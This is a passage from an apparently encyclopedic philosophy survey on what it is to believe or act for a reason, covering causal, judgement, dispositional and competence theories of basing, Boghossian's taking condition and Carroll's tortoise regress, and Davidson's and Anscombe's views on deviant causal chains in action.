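On the causal route, the reason must produce the belief or help to sustain it through an internal chain, in which every link is a belief, perception, sensation or inference. Plantinga's chain from Sylvia to his sore leg fails because dropping a cup is none of these. The person must also not have rejected the reason. Suppose someone thinks that all great poets are revolutionaries and that Pablo Neruda was a revolutionary, and concludes that Neruda was a great poet. Later he sees that this doesn't follow, but he learns that Neruda won the Nobel Prize in Literature, whose winners he thinks are all great poets. He still accepts his old premises and his conclusion, but those premises are no longer his reason for it.

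On the judgement route, the person must judge, or be directly aware, that the reason is good, and must have no contrary judgement. The reason need not cause the belief, but the reason and the belief must both help to explain, through internal chains, why she makes the judgement. Lehrer's lawyer qualifies, because he works through the argument and then judges that it supports his client's innocence. Ezekiel doesn't, because his judgement comes from Exidor's say-so.

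Critics can object that this is ad hoc. Basing is presumably one relation, and an "either this or that" definition looks like two theories combined just to give the right verdict on the lawyer case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Korcz's behalf that both routes are ways of taking account of how a reason bears on a belief. A person can do this by letting the reason influence her belief or by thinking about the reason and accepting it, and a theory that left out either would miss something that human minds do.

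The answer works better for the judgement route than for the causal route. Wilt's belief about lettuce causes his football forecast through a random fault in his brain, and he has taken no account of how lettuce bears on football. Yet no event outside his mind comes between the two beliefs, unless we count the fault itself. To count it, we would have to distinguish it from the ordinary brain activity between any two beliefs, and Korcz concedes that he cannot fully specify which events are internal in the right way. So the causal route allows cases that the unifying idea would exclude.

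### A judgement that puts the reason to work

Ye holds that basing requires both a cause and a judgement. A belief is based on a reason if and only if the reason causes the belief, and the person's judgement that the reason supports the belief causes the reason to have this effect.

Ye explains the idea with a distinction from Fred Dretske. When someone clicks a computer mouse and the screen changes, the click is the *triggering* cause. The engineers who built the computer so that a click would have this effect supplied the *structuring* cause. In the same way, Anna's exam results trigger her belief that she will get an A, and they can do so because she believes that such results support it. Plantinga doesn't think that seeing Sylvia supports the claim that his leg hurts, so the theory excludes his case, whether the causal chain is direct or indirect.

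Ye rejects the simpler view that a belief is based on a reason when the reason and the judgement jointly cause the belief. Suppose a man thinks that the room is hot and that this supports the claim that he is perspiring. The two thoughts together excite him, the excitement makes him perspire, and he notices and believes that he is perspiring. The thoughts jointly cause his belief, but the heat of the room is not his reason for it.

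A small change to the example seems to cause trouble for Ye as well. Suppose the man finds evidence thrilling, so that the thought of the hot room excites him only *because* he takes it to support the claim that he is perspiring. His judgement then explains why thinking of the hot room leads him to think he is perspiring, as Ye requires. But he still believes this only because he feels the sweat. Ye could require the judgement to operate in the normal way, but then someone has to say what the normal way is.

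The theory also helps explain what it is to base a belief *properly* on a good reason. According to Ye, the belief that the reason supports the conclusion must itself be justified. The detective who relied on tea leaves to interpret the fingerprints and testimony fails this test. So does a detective who reads the evidence well and then learns that his coffee contained a drug that undetectably impairs reasoning. His evidence still points to the suspect, but he is no longer justified in believing that it does, so he can't properly base his belief on it.

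Ye uses the drugged coffee example to argue that the judgement must be a belief, not just a disposition to go from the evidence to the conclusion, since the disposition may be as reliable as ever. But the example may show only that *doubting* whether the evidence supports the conclusion undermines the detective's belief. Doubt could do this even if the detective didn't need to believe that the evidence supported the conclusion before the doubt arose.

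### The taking condition and Carroll's tortoise

Philosophers who study inference debate much the same question. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, describes someone who wakes up, recalls that it rained last night, knows that if it rained then the streets are wet, and concludes that they are wet. He holds that inferring involves taking one's premises to support one's conclusion and drawing the conclusion because of that, which is known as the taking condition. Valaris traces the condition to Gottlob Frege, who described inferring as judging something because one is aware of other truths that justify it.

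To distinguish inference from association, Boghossian describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second because of its content, but he hasn't inferred the second from the first. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), Boghossian adds that when people infer, they establish a reason for believing something, and others can hold them responsible for how well they do it. He denies on this ground that computers infer, since we hold at most their designers, builders or users responsible.

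A story that Lewis Carroll published in 1895 shows how the condition might lead to a regress. A tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles gets him to grant that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true, and writes this down as a third premise. The tortoise then asks why he should accept the conclusion given all three. Achilles has to add a fourth premise, and so on without end. If taking the premises to support the conclusion means adding a premise to that effect, nobody could ever finish an inference.

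Leite thinks Achilles' mistake was to write the principle down among the premises. Suppose someone sees litmus paper turn red and infers that the solution is acidic. She wouldn't infer this unless she thought red litmus paper was good evidence of acid, but that thought guides her inference without being a premise. Leite observes that the usual causal test can't distinguish guiding an inference from serving as a premise, because she would give up her conclusion if she lost either belief. Ye tries to separate the two roles by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes.

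Boghossian divides the problem in two. One part is that if a thinker can reach the taking state only by inference, she will need an earlier taking state for that inference, and so on. He replies that in basic cases the support strikes her as obvious, and that this intuition needs no inference. Valaris objects that takings can be irrational, but how things strike a person can't be. In his example, Tom believes that certain spots on a man's face are the mark of a demon and a sign of coming death. The spots are in fact a symptom of a fatal disease, but Tom is not justified in taking them as evidence that the man will die.

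The view must also explain how the thinker gets from the taking state to the conclusion without a further inference. Boghossian compares the thinker to a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. The intention controls his strokes without his having to reason from it. Smithies disagrees in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, arguing that the player hits a backhand because he believes the ball is coming to his left. This belief combines with his conditional intention as premises combine in an inference, but too fast to be conscious. Boghossian could reply that this isn't inference because the player doesn't take one thing to support another, but that reply assumes the taking condition, which is in dispute.

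Wright (2012) concludes from the regress that philosophers should drop the taking condition. *Inference and the taking condition* proposes a milder remedy, on which taking is an aspect of believing the premises rather than a separate belief. Leite ends up giving beliefs a smaller part than his starting point suggested. If recognising that a premise supports a conclusion were just one more representation in the mind, the thinker would need another representation to recognise that the first was relevant. He says she instead needs abilities to move from one thought to another.

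### Inference without taking

Smithies argues that the taking condition would deprive people of knowledge they plainly have, not that it is incoherent. Someone goes to bed wondering whether a friend will cancel tomorrow's bike ride and wakes up knowing that he will, because the forecast is for rain and he hates riding in it. She hasn't consciously considered any of this, but her knowledge depends on what she knew about the forecast and the friend. A toddler hears the front door and says "Dada!", and a dog hears it and fetches a ball. It is hard to see how they know who is there except by inference.

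Boghossian replies that takings can be tacit. A person who has used an iPhone for a while no longer thinks about the rules for operating it, though they still guide her. He conjectures that children acquire a general notion of support at about three or four, when they learn to tell appearance from reality. These replies handle the bike ride example better than the toddler example. Smithies accepts that reflective adults usually do believe, at least in the background, that their premises support their conclusions. But he suggests that they may believe this *because* they are disposed to draw the inference, in which case the taking can't explain why they draw it.

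He also points out that inference is only one kind of basing. A child can choose chocolate ice cream because she likes it, or be sad because she has lost a toy, without representing these things as reasons. If basing in general doesn't require taking, defenders of the condition need to explain why inference does. Boghossian's answer is that inferring is something people do and can be held responsible for. Smithies replies that we also blame people for ignoring what is in front of their eyes, yet Boghossian doesn't think perceptual belief requires taking.

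The condition also doesn't clearly separate inference from association. Suppose the depressive thinks he is having fun and does take this to support the claim that the world is full of suffering, and these two thoughts together make him believe, by association, that he is the King of Spain. He hasn't inferred this. Smithies argues that if the same two thoughts led him by the same process to believe that the world is full of suffering, he wouldn't have inferred that either, though he would believe it because of his premise and because he took the premise to support it. The condition requires him to draw the conclusion *because of* the taking, but it doesn't specify which kind of "because" is needed. This is the problem of deviant chains again, and Smithies suspects that it has no solution and that we may have to leave inference undefined.

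The oddity of the man with the moles still needs explaining. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) compares it to G. E. Moore's paradox, the absurdity of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe it". The paper argues that a theory of inference should have to explain this kind of oddity instead of meeting the taking condition. That seems a fairer test, since it doesn't assume that a separate state of taking is the explanation.

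### Rules built into the mind

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, try to distinguish inference from association without appealing to the thinker's beliefs about whether the premises support the conclusion. On their account, a rule is built into a mind's architecture if the mind moves from thoughts of one form to thoughts of another form whenever nothing interferes. The mind need not represent the rule. For example, if someone has the rule for inferring "q" from "p" and "if p then q" built in, and thinks that it rained and that if it rained the streets are wet, they will come to think that the streets are wet unless something interferes. Carroll's regress doesn't arise, because the rule is neither a premise nor a belief.

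To count as inference, the move must depend on the logical structure of the thoughts, whatever they are about. This excludes Wilt, since no logical rule leads from thoughts about lettuce to thoughts about football. It also implies a difference between inference and association that psychologists can test. A person who learns that bananas are really red will stop inferring that something is yellow from the fact that it is a banana. But learning that two things are unrelated doesn't break an association between them, which fades only as the person repeatedly encounters one without the other.

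Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment in which Reverberi and colleagues showed people a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds, then flashed "p" for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for them to notice. This made "q" easier to process, but flashing "q" did not make "p" easier. If people had merely associated the two because the sentence mentioned both, the effect should have worked in either direction. The result suggests that people draw some simple inferences without consciously thinking about whether the premises support the conclusion, though it doesn't rule out the tacit takings that Boghossian believes in.

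In Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's view, a built-in rule is enough for *implicit* taking, because the rule guides the thinker to the conclusion. They reserve *explicit* taking for people who are also disposed to endorse the step by thinking "p, therefore q". They imagine a radical logician who argues that the rule "p; if p then q; so q" is invalid, but whose mind has it built in like everyone else's. She thinks that apples are red and that red things are coloured, and finds herself thinking that apples are coloured, though she would reject the step if she noticed it.

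By their account she has made an inference that involves only implicit taking. Leite would presumably say that she hasn't based her belief on those premises, since she doesn't regard them as supporting it. Her case makes the two sides easier to compare than the toddler's does, because she has all the concepts she needs. The premises lead her to her belief in a way that depends on what follows from them, which isn't true of Wilt and his lettuce. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum leave open whether she follows the rule or only some part of her mind does, and a defender of the taking condition will want that settled before calling the premises *her* reasons.

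## The view that basing is an exercise of the thinker's own competence

It is unclear whether the radical logician draws her conclusion or it merely comes to her. Titus and Carter, in *What the Tortoise Should Do*, think most theories of basing have trouble with this difference. They call a mental process a "widget" if it turns some thoughts into others without the thinker appreciating how the first bear on the second. A theory of basing has to distinguish reasoning from having a widget, and they argue that a dilemma prevents the usual theories from doing so.

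One option is to describe basing in neutral terms such as "causing" or "sustaining", which apply to all sorts of processes. Suppose someone outside on a cold day wants to get warm, and this desire makes her believe that she will find a way to. She might be thinking wishfully, or she might be responding to the fact that she can normally satisfy desires of that kind, in which case her belief may be rational. The two cases differ in how she treats her desire, but in both the desire directly causes the belief, so McCain's requirement that the cause be direct doesn't distinguish them.

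The other option is to add a principle or judgement that links the reason to the belief. But a thinker can judge that a reason supports a belief without basing the belief on that reason. Turri describes Martin, who believes that there is water under the surface of Mars and that the conditions for life are abundant, and judges both to be good evidence of life elsewhere in the universe. Martin is exhausted, so he neglects the first and believes in extraterrestrial life only because of the second. A theory therefore has to explain how the judgement connects the reason to the belief. If the judgement merely helps to trigger the belief, it may be part of a widget. If the thinker must also regard the judgement as relevant, she seems to need a further judgement, and Carroll's regress begins. Leite replies that the judgement is not a premise, but this doesn't satisfy Titus and Carter, because a background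 belief could be part of a widget too.

### Beliefs that stand or fall with their bases

On dispositional accounts, whether a belief is based on a reason depends on what would happen to the belief if things changed. Evans (2012), in *The problem of the basing relation*, sets out to refine the observation that beliefs "stand or fall with their bases". In the simple form Bondy gives, basing depends on a disposition to revise or drop the belief on losing the reason. Anna has this disposition towards her exam results and Barry doesn't. She has it even while asleep, just as a glass is fragile while it sits on a shelf.

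Sylvan alters Wilt's case so that the fault in Wilt's brain sustains his football forecast instead of producing it. He uses the altered case against the view that whatever sustains a belief is its basis, but it also shows what is wrong with the simple form. If Wilt found that his lettuce was fresh after all, he would stop believing that the Patriots will win twelve games, even though the state of the lettuce is not his reason for believing it.

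Vahid's *Dispositions and the problem of the basing relation* also argues against earlier attempts to exclude deviant chains by appealing to dispositions. Bondy and Carter's *Well-Founded Belief* summarises his own proposal as the view that propositional justification is a disposition and doxastic justification is its manifestation. On this view, Barry's exam results give him a justification that is never manifested in his belief, much as a fragile glass may never break. Wilt's lettuce gives him no justification for his forecast, so there is nothing to manifest. But Bobby's fortune cookie also gives him no justification, and yet it is his reason for expecting to see his friend, so the proposal needs a supplement to cover bad reasons. It also needs an account of what it is for a disposition to manifest itself.

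### Manifesting a habit of thought

Turri explains manifestation with pairs of examples. In the first pair, a baby knocks a glass of juice off a table and the glass breaks, while in the other example someone knocks a glass carafe off a table and Turri catches it because he knows glass is fragile. Fragility helps explain both outcomes, but only the breaking manifests it. In the second pair, a microwave oven boils a cup of water by heating it, or a wire in the oven catches fire and the fire boils the water. The boiling manifests the oven's power to boil water only in the first case. Turri doesn't define manifestation because he thinks people understand it well enough to sort cases like these.

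On his theory, a belief is based on a reason if and only if the reason's causing the belief manifests at least some of the person's cognitive traits. A cognitive trait is a disposition or habit of forming or keeping beliefs in certain circumstances. Examples include trusting what other people say and a shepherd's habit of judging from the look of the sky that a storm is coming.

Wilt's forecast comes from a random fault and manifests no habit, so the lettuce is not his reason. The whole step from reason to belief must also manifest the trait. When Plantinga spills his tea, he manifests a habit of believing that he is in pain when he feels pain, but he has no habit of concluding from Sylvia's presence that he is in pain. Turri compares this case to that of a pianist whose rousing performance of Mozart inspires him to take up dancing. His musical ability helps bring about his first good pirouette,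 but the pirouette doesn't manifest that ability.

If Wilt's fault were permanent, it might seem to give him a new habit. Turri accepts something close to this. He says that if a person really were disposed to trust such a strange connection, it would be quite plausible that the belief was based on that reason. But a person can have a disposition without trusting it. Sylvan imagines someone who thinks there is no connection between a consideration and the belief it sustains, although the disposition that links them is part of her flawed cognitive character. Suppose a man habitually distrusts people with beards, knows that he does, thinks beards have nothing to do with honesty, and is trying to stop. When he finds himself believing that a bearded salesman is lying, Turri's theory implies that the beard is his reason. That is harder to accept about him than about a man who hides his prejudice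 from himself.

Titus and Carter's own counterexample is weaker. Someone believes that a drug will make her a committed runner, so she takes it. The drug makes her believe that running is the most important pastime for her health, and directs her natural determination towards running. Titus and Carter say that her first belief causes the second in a way that manifests her traits, but is not her reason for it. Turri can answer that determination is not a habit of forming beliefs, and that she has no habit of moving from the first belief to the second.

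### So-Hyun and the Chinese Crested

Neta, in *Basing Is Conjuring*, gives an example in which a good reason helps to explain a belief that isn't based on it. So-Hyun sees a hairless dog and recalls that hairless dogs that look like that are typically Chinese Cresteds. At the same moment, her friend Adede points at it and calls it a Chinese Crested. So-Hyun now has two independent reasons to believe that it is one. But she doesn't trust Adede about dogs, although her evidence shows that she should. Adede's remark only made her notice the dog and recall what she knew about the breed. The remark is a good reason for her belief, she is aware of it, and it helps to explain why she has the belief, but she bases the belief only on what she recalls about the breed.

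Neta considers the suggestion that the thinker's basis is the reason whose loss would undermine her belief. Her belief would no longer be justified if she learned that Chinese Cresteds look quite different, but it would still be justified if she learned that Adede had said something else. Neta thinks this suggestion picks out the right reason but gets the explanation backwards. Her belief would lose its justification if she lost the reason *because* it is based on that reason. The simple dispositional account is open to the same objection.

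The suggestion also doesn't explain one way a belief can lose justification. Suppose an eminent statistician who can read minds assures So-Hyun that her total evidence does not support her conclusion. Her belief is now less justified, even though she has no new grounds for doubting any of that evidence and no separate evidence that the dog belongs to another breed. Neta calls this "side defeat", because the doubt concerns the connection between the reason and the belief. He thinks that a theory of basing should explain why such doubts matter, and that two familiar theories fail to do so.

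On the doxastic theory, which Neta calls representationalist, side defeat undermines the judgement that the reason supports the belief. Neta imagines strong evidence that the more accurately people judge what a reason supports, the less likely their own belief is to respond to that reason. Someone who accepted this evidence could remain sure that her reason was good, yet have to doubt that it was what moved her. Her belief would lose its justification even though her judgement about support was unaffected.

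Dispositionalists hold that to base a belief on a reason is to exercise a disposition to form that belief when one accepts the reason. Neta imagines a thinker with false but justified beliefs about her own dispositions. So-Hyun would be such a thinker if the dog's looks led her to her belief about its breed, but she had excellent grounds for thinking that its bark did. If she then got evidence that looks are a poor guide to breed, she would seem to have no reason to change her mind, because she would justifiably think that her belief did not depend on looks.

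According to Neta, the representational account leaves out what actually explains the belief, and the dispositional account leaves out the thinker's own grasp of that explanation. Neither argument is conclusive. Valaris, commenting on Neta's draft, doubted that the psychological finding made sense, since a person who accepts a reason and sees that a conclusion follows from it seems, in doing so, to believe the conclusion for that reason. Neta granted this but held that the belief might still be unjustified. A dispositionalist can answer the second argument by saying that So-Hyun's belief has lost its justification and that she is in no position to know this.

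Neta's own theory appeals to a kind of mental pointing. Someone who thinks "that colour" picks out a thing and classifies it as a colour. In basing, he says, the thinker picks out an explanatory connection between her reason and her belief, and classifies it as one that justifies the belief. The connection exists only because she picks it out. Neta compares this to marrying two people by pronouncing them husband and wife, and so calls basing "conjuring". If the connection could exist beforehand, a brain fault might produce both a link between two thoughts and the impression that it was a good one. What So-Hyun recalls explains her belief because she treats it as justifying that belief, whereas Adede's remark explains the belief only by jogging her memory.

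In *The Basing Relation*, Neta (2019) presents the theory as combining the two views he criticises. On this theory, to base a belief on a reason is to exercise a disposition, and the exercise is the particular one it is because the thinker represents it, as her own, as justifying the belief.

This may still require too much. Neta says that any child old enough to ask why the chicken crossed the road has the concept his account requires. He accepts that infants and animals may lack it, and holds that their beliefs are neither justified nor unjustified. One commenter objected that if the mental pointing is conscious, it must be rare, and if it is unconscious, only psychological evidence could show that it happens. Neta replied that people can discover by reflection which rules of language they unconsciously follow. That makes unconscious pointing possible, but gives little reason to think it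 happens whenever someone believes for a reason. Titus and Carter add that the disposition in Neta's account might itself be a widget that produces the belief whenever the reason and the representation are both present.

Sylvan's alternative is less demanding. He observes that cats can treat things as prey without having the concept of prey, and suggests that people can treat something as a reason without having the concept of a reason. On the view he shares with Errol Lord, treating something as a reason is a competence. A belief is based on a reason when the thinker treats considerations of that kind as reasons for beliefs of that kind, and when the reason explains the belief because she treats them that way.

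### Using what one thinks in order to know

Titus and Carter also explain basing in terms of competence, but they start from knowledge. They think philosophers have confused what basing is with what makes it happen. Someone can understand that a thermostat is a device that regulates temperature without knowing whether a particular one controls a gas heater or an electric one. They argue that a theory can likewise describe basing in terms of minds, aims and good performance, and leave it to other work to explain how brains do it.

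Their theory is "knowledge-first" because it explains belief and justification in terms of knowledge, whereas philosophers have more often done the reverse. It is a "virtue" theory because it holds that knowing something manifests a competence to know, much as swimming manifests a competence to swim. On this view, to believe something is to aim at knowing it, though not always consciously, just as a person who has put a cake in the oven, set a timer and gone for a nap is still baking a cake, because she is ready to do whatever the baking next requires. Even a competent person can fail through bad luck, and then her belief is justified but is not knowledge.

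Titus and Carter distinguish competence from a widget by introducing "proper practical respect" for what it takes to achieve one's aim. In their example, the gymnast Simone Biles crosses a balance beam, attending to the feel of it under her feet and correcting for each shift in her balance. She needs no further thought about what the crossing requires, because her alertness to it is part of how she moves. Careless people lack this respect, whatever they may think about the task. A person who reasons well is alert in the same way to what it takes to know, so she takes her reasons to support her conclusion *in* reasoning from them. Titus and Carter hold that no regress starts, because this taking is not a separate attitude.

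On their definition, a person bases a belief on a reason when she uses a thought in aiming to know the thing she believes, and her use of it is sensitive to whether it is a belief, an intention or something else. She bases the belief *properly* when she uses the thought competently, in exercising a competence to know. So-Hyun uses what she recalls about Chinese Cresteds to work out what the dog is, and doesn't use Adede's testimony. Carroll's tortoise accepts the premises but doesn't use them, and Wilt doesn't use his lettuce to find out about football.

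A person can base a belief on something that is false, or even unjustified. Titus and Carter borrow Peter Klein's example of the Ptolemaic astronomers, who knew where the stars would be on the basis of a false theory.

### Circularity, competence and bad reasoning

An obvious worry about this definition is that "using what one thinks" is just another name for basing. Titus and Carter reply that the definition places basing in a larger class, doing one thing in order to do another, as when someone raises a finger to hail a cab. In basing, the further aim is to know. But a person who raises her finger to hail a cab does so for a reason, which is that it may bring a cab. If using a means always involves acting for a reason, the theory explains believing for a reason in terms of acting for a reason, which needs explaining just as much. Titus and Carter leave the basing of decisions and intentions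 to another paper.

Other theories in this family also rely on unexplained notions. Turri leaves manifestation undefined, and Sylvan does the same with competence. Turri argues that connecting one familiar notion to others, such as causation and disposition, is still progress. Sylvan justifies using competence on the grounds that it also helps to explain knowledge, perception and action. Both defences are reasonable, but they make it harder to criticise Boghossian for treating rule-following as unanalysable. Titus and Carter complain that this leaves basing largely mysterious, but Boghossian could say much the same about practical respect.

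It is also unclear what counts as a competence. Reliability can't be enough, since a widget can be reliable. Titus and Carter say that practical respect distinguishes a competence from mere reliability. An earlier theory of Sylvan's defined respect by a set of dispositions, and they argue that a widget could have those dispositions. A critic can ask why a widget couldn't also make every correction that Biles makes on the beam. Titus and Carter would have to answer either that something that adjusted itself in all those ways, in pursuit of an aim, would no longer be a widget, or that it would lack a point of view that no list of dispositions captures.

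Titus and Carter's appeal to competence also implies that what a body of evidence supports depends on who has it. A woman whose experience has made her sensitive to sexism may be justified in believing that a remark was sexist when a man with the same evidence would not be. Titus and Carter welcome this result. Philosophers who think evidence supports the same conclusions for everyone will count it against the theory or say that the woman's experience gives her more evidence.

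Bad reasoning is a problem for all views of this kind, because people who reason badly seem to believe for reasons without showing much competence. Turri can account for most bad reasoning, since his cognitive traits can be bad habits. For example, some people habitually reason that if it rained, the streets are wet, and it didn't rain, so the streets are dry. A one-time mistake is harder for him to account for, unless it manifests some broader habit. Sylvan uses "competence" in a thin sense, so that someone can show competence in following a bad rule, just as someone who carries out a foolish plan still shows an ability to do what she intends.

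Titus and Carter require competence only for proper basing. Bobby uses the fortune cookie in aiming to know whether he will see his friend, so the cookie is his basis, though a poor one. They say wishful thinking proper is probably not basing at all, because the person doesn't take the wish to be a good reason. On that view Barry's belief has no basis. They admit that cases become less clear the further they are from good reasoning. If someone sees that it is sunny outside and comes to believe that there is a pink elephant down the hall, they doubt that the belief is based on what the person saw. They count it in their theory's favour that it leaves such cases vague, but the theory therefore gives little help with the cases where people disagree.

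This family of views does better with *good* reasoning. In *Prime Time (for the Basing Relation)*, Lord and Sylvan call believing for a good reason a distinctive achievement, which takes more than believing for a reason that happens to be good. This fits the case of the detective who relied on tea leaves to interpret his evidence. He had a good reason, but he had no competence that connected its being good with his believing for it.

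### What the three families require of a thinker

| Family | What the reason must do | What the thinker must do | A hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (McCain) | Cause or sustain the belief directly | Nothing more | Wilt, whose belief about lettuce causes his forecast |
| Judgement (Tolliver, Leite, Ye) | Cause the belief in Ye's theory, but not in the purest versions | Judge that the reason supports the belief, or commit herself to it | The toddler who hears the front door and says "Dada!" |
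| Competence (Turri, Titus and Carter) | Lead to the belief through the thinker's own habit or ability | Exercise that habit or ability, with no separate judgement | The man who is fighting his prejudice about beards, for Turri |

Neta's view falls between the last two families, because he requires the thinker to represent her reason as justifying her belief but treats this representing as part of exercising her competence.

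The families of theories also differ on the lawyer whose evidence the brain scientists have made inert. Her belief is not based on that evidence according to causal theories, but it is according to the purest judgement theories. Turri must agree with the causal theorists, since the evidence causes nothing. For Titus and Carter, the answer depends on whether she can *use* evidence that makes no difference to what she believes.

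## What it is to act for a reason

The difference between Anna and Barry also arises in action. Suppose a man wants to lose weight and believes that exercise will help, but exercises only because he likes the company at the gym. The 1963 paper that opens Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) is about what is missing in cases like this. Davidson points out that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without that being the reason why he did it. The problem is to say what more it would take for the man to have exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight.

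Davidson answers that the reason must cause the action. He calls the agent's reason a primary reason and divides it into two parts. One is a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind, such as a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim. The other is a belief that this action is of that kind. The man at the gym has both the attitude and the belief, but they don't cause him to exercise.

A reason explains an action only under some descriptions of it. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. He counts this as one action with four descriptions. Wanting to turn on the light is his reason for flipping the switch, but he has no reason for alerting the prowler.

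When Davidson wrote, many philosophers thought reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, Actions, and the Will*, a history of the debate, gives him most of the credit for overturning that consensus. His opponent A. I. Melden held that a reason explains an action by redescribing it. We see a driver raise his arm, learn that he is signalling a turn, and understand what he is doing. Davidson agrees that this explains the action, but only if the driver raised his arm *in order to* signal. A driver who knows he ought to signal might raise his arm at the right moment to wave to a friend, and then his reason for signalling would not explain why he raised it.

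Another objection is that causes require laws, and no strict law connects reasons with actions. Davidson replies that two events can fall under a law even if we don't know which descriptions the law uses. A hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* might cause a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, but nobody would look for a law about events reported on those pages. Similarly, the law that covers a reason and an action might describe them in the terms of physics or neurology.

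These replies show at most that reasons *can* be causes. Davidson's positive argument is that nobody has explained the "because" in any other way. Turri's argument about belief has the same form and the same weakness, since a better rival explanation would defeat either argument.

### The climber

By 1973 Davidson had come to despair of "spelling out" the way in which attitudes must cause an action if they are to be the agent's reasons for it. He imagines a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that he could be rid of them by loosening his hold. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens. They are the sort of attitudes that would give him a reason to let go, but he didn't let go for that reason, or even intentionally.

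The climber case raises the same problem for action that Plantinga's spilled tea raises for belief. But an action can also go astray after the agent has begun it. In a case that Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but his gunshot sets off a stampede of wild pigs, and they kill the person he was aiming at. The man fired for a reason, but it seems wrong to say that he killed his victim intentionally. David Armstrong proposed that an intended result must come about roughly as the agent planned in his practical reasoning, which here means through a bullet. Davidson wasn't sure whether this solved the problem of the pigs, but he was sure that it didn't solve the problem of the climber, because there the causal process goes wrong inside the agent, before he has done anything.

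Adding that the climber must first come to want to loosen his hold doesn't help. We still have to ask how his original attitudes produced this want, and how the want led to his hand opening. Suppose he calmly decides to let go, and is then so horrified by his decision that his hands shake and the rope slips. He decided for a reason, but the rope still slipped by accident.

Tännsjö argues in *On deviant causal chains* that a causal theory doesn't need a general criterion for separating good causal chains from bad ones. That may be right about people, whose behaviour we are used to judging case by case, but it would be less helpful with an unfamiliar kind of agent. Other causal theorists have turned to dispositions, as Turri did for belief.

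### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Elizabeth Anscombe thought it was a mistake to look for the right kind of cause. In *Intention* (1957), she defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Someone who says "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" has answered a "Why?" question, but with a mental cause rather than a reason. The question in Anscombe's sense also doesn't apply if the person didn't know she was doing the thing. Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, describes someone who sprays his lawn with grass killer, thinking it is weed killer. He can tell us why he is spraying his lawn, but if we ask why he is spraying grass killer on it, he can only be surprised. But "No particular reason" is a proper answer to Anscombe's question, so on Singh's reading a person can act intentionally without acting for a reason.

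Anscombe's best-known example is a man who moves his arm up and down, which works a pump, which fills a house's water supply, which poisons the people inside. If we ask why he is moving his arm, he can say he is pumping; if we ask why he is pumping, he can say he is filling the supply; and so on. Singh takes this to show how reasons belong to the structure of an action, which comes from the man's understanding of each step as a means to the next. On this view, his reason is part of what he is doing, so it can't be a separate event that sets his arm in motion.

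The climber is no problem for this view, because he didn't understand the loosening of his hold as a way to get rid of the weight. Anscombe used such cases against Davidson. She argued that even if someone found the "right" causal connection, we could still ask whether the agent had acted for the sake of the end.

Davidson's original challenge also applies to Anscombe, though. He imagines someone with two motives for poisoning Charles: to save him pain and to get him out of the way. The poisoner may be wrong about which motive made him do it. Suppose he sincerely thinks of the poisoning as an act of mercy, but is moved only by the wish to be rid of Charles. If his own understanding of the action settles what his reason is, then mercy is his reason. Singh accepts that Anscombe has to deny that agents can be mistaken in this way, and expects many readers to find this harder to accept than her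 rejection of causes. The denial seems to me too implausible to accept. Anscombe's view captures what the climber lacks, but a person can see an action as serving an end and still be moved by something else.

### Are reasons facts or states of mind?

Davidson's primary reasons are states of mind, but Dancy, in *Acting for a Good Reason* (2000), argues that the reasons for which people act are states of affairs. In a later paper, *Two Ways of Explaining Actions*, he gives the example of helping a woman because she is in trouble and nobody else is around. The reason to help her is that she is in trouble, not that the helper *believes* she is. If the helper can act for that good reason, then what moves him must be the same kind of thing as what favours his action.

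False beliefs are the main difficulty for this view, since Desdemona's infidelity can't explain why Othello killed her if she was faithful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy now says that what explains the killing is that Othello did it *for the reason that* she was unfaithful, which doesn't commit us to saying that she was. Others who deny that reasons are mental states tie reasons more closely to facts. Alvarez (2016), in *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality*, holds that all reasons are facts, and elsewhere she says that people who act on falsehoods have merely apparent reasons. John Hyman, replying to Dancy in *Acting for reasons*, says that, in one sense, nobody can act for the reason that something is so without *knowing* that it is so.

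Freitag (2024), in *Reasons and 'because'*, defends the view that reasons for acting are mental states. Opponents consider a case in which Mary says, "I go to London because John is there." She is thinking about John and not about her own mind, so they conclude that her reason must be a fact about John. Freitag replies that this doesn't follow, because Mary is *expressing* a belief and showing that her intention rests on it. If she said that she was going because certain neurons had fired, she would instead be reporting a cause. On his view the belief is her reason, though she doesn't mention it, just as someone who says "It's raining" expresses a belief without talking about beliefs.

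Fogal, in *Deflationary Pluralism about Motivating Reasons*, doubts that we have to choose. If Sasha left early, we might say that her reason was that a storm was coming, that her reason was to avoid the storm, or that she left because she wanted to avoid it. Fogal calls these factual, teleological and primary reasons. The first cites a fact she was aware of, the second her goal, and the third her state of mind. All three answer the question of why Sasha left, and they complement each other.

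This result separates the dispute over what kind of thing a reason is from the dispute over what it takes to act because of one. A causal theorist can agree with Dancy that Sasha's reason was the storm, and add that she left for that reason only if her belief about the storm helped cause her to leave.

### Must the agent see the reason as a reason?

The dispute over the taking condition also arises for action. On Anscombe's account, someone who acts from a motive such as revenge or gratitude must think of something as good or bad, and of her own action as doing good or harm. Many philosophers hold, more generally, that people act for a reason only if they regard it as a normative reason.

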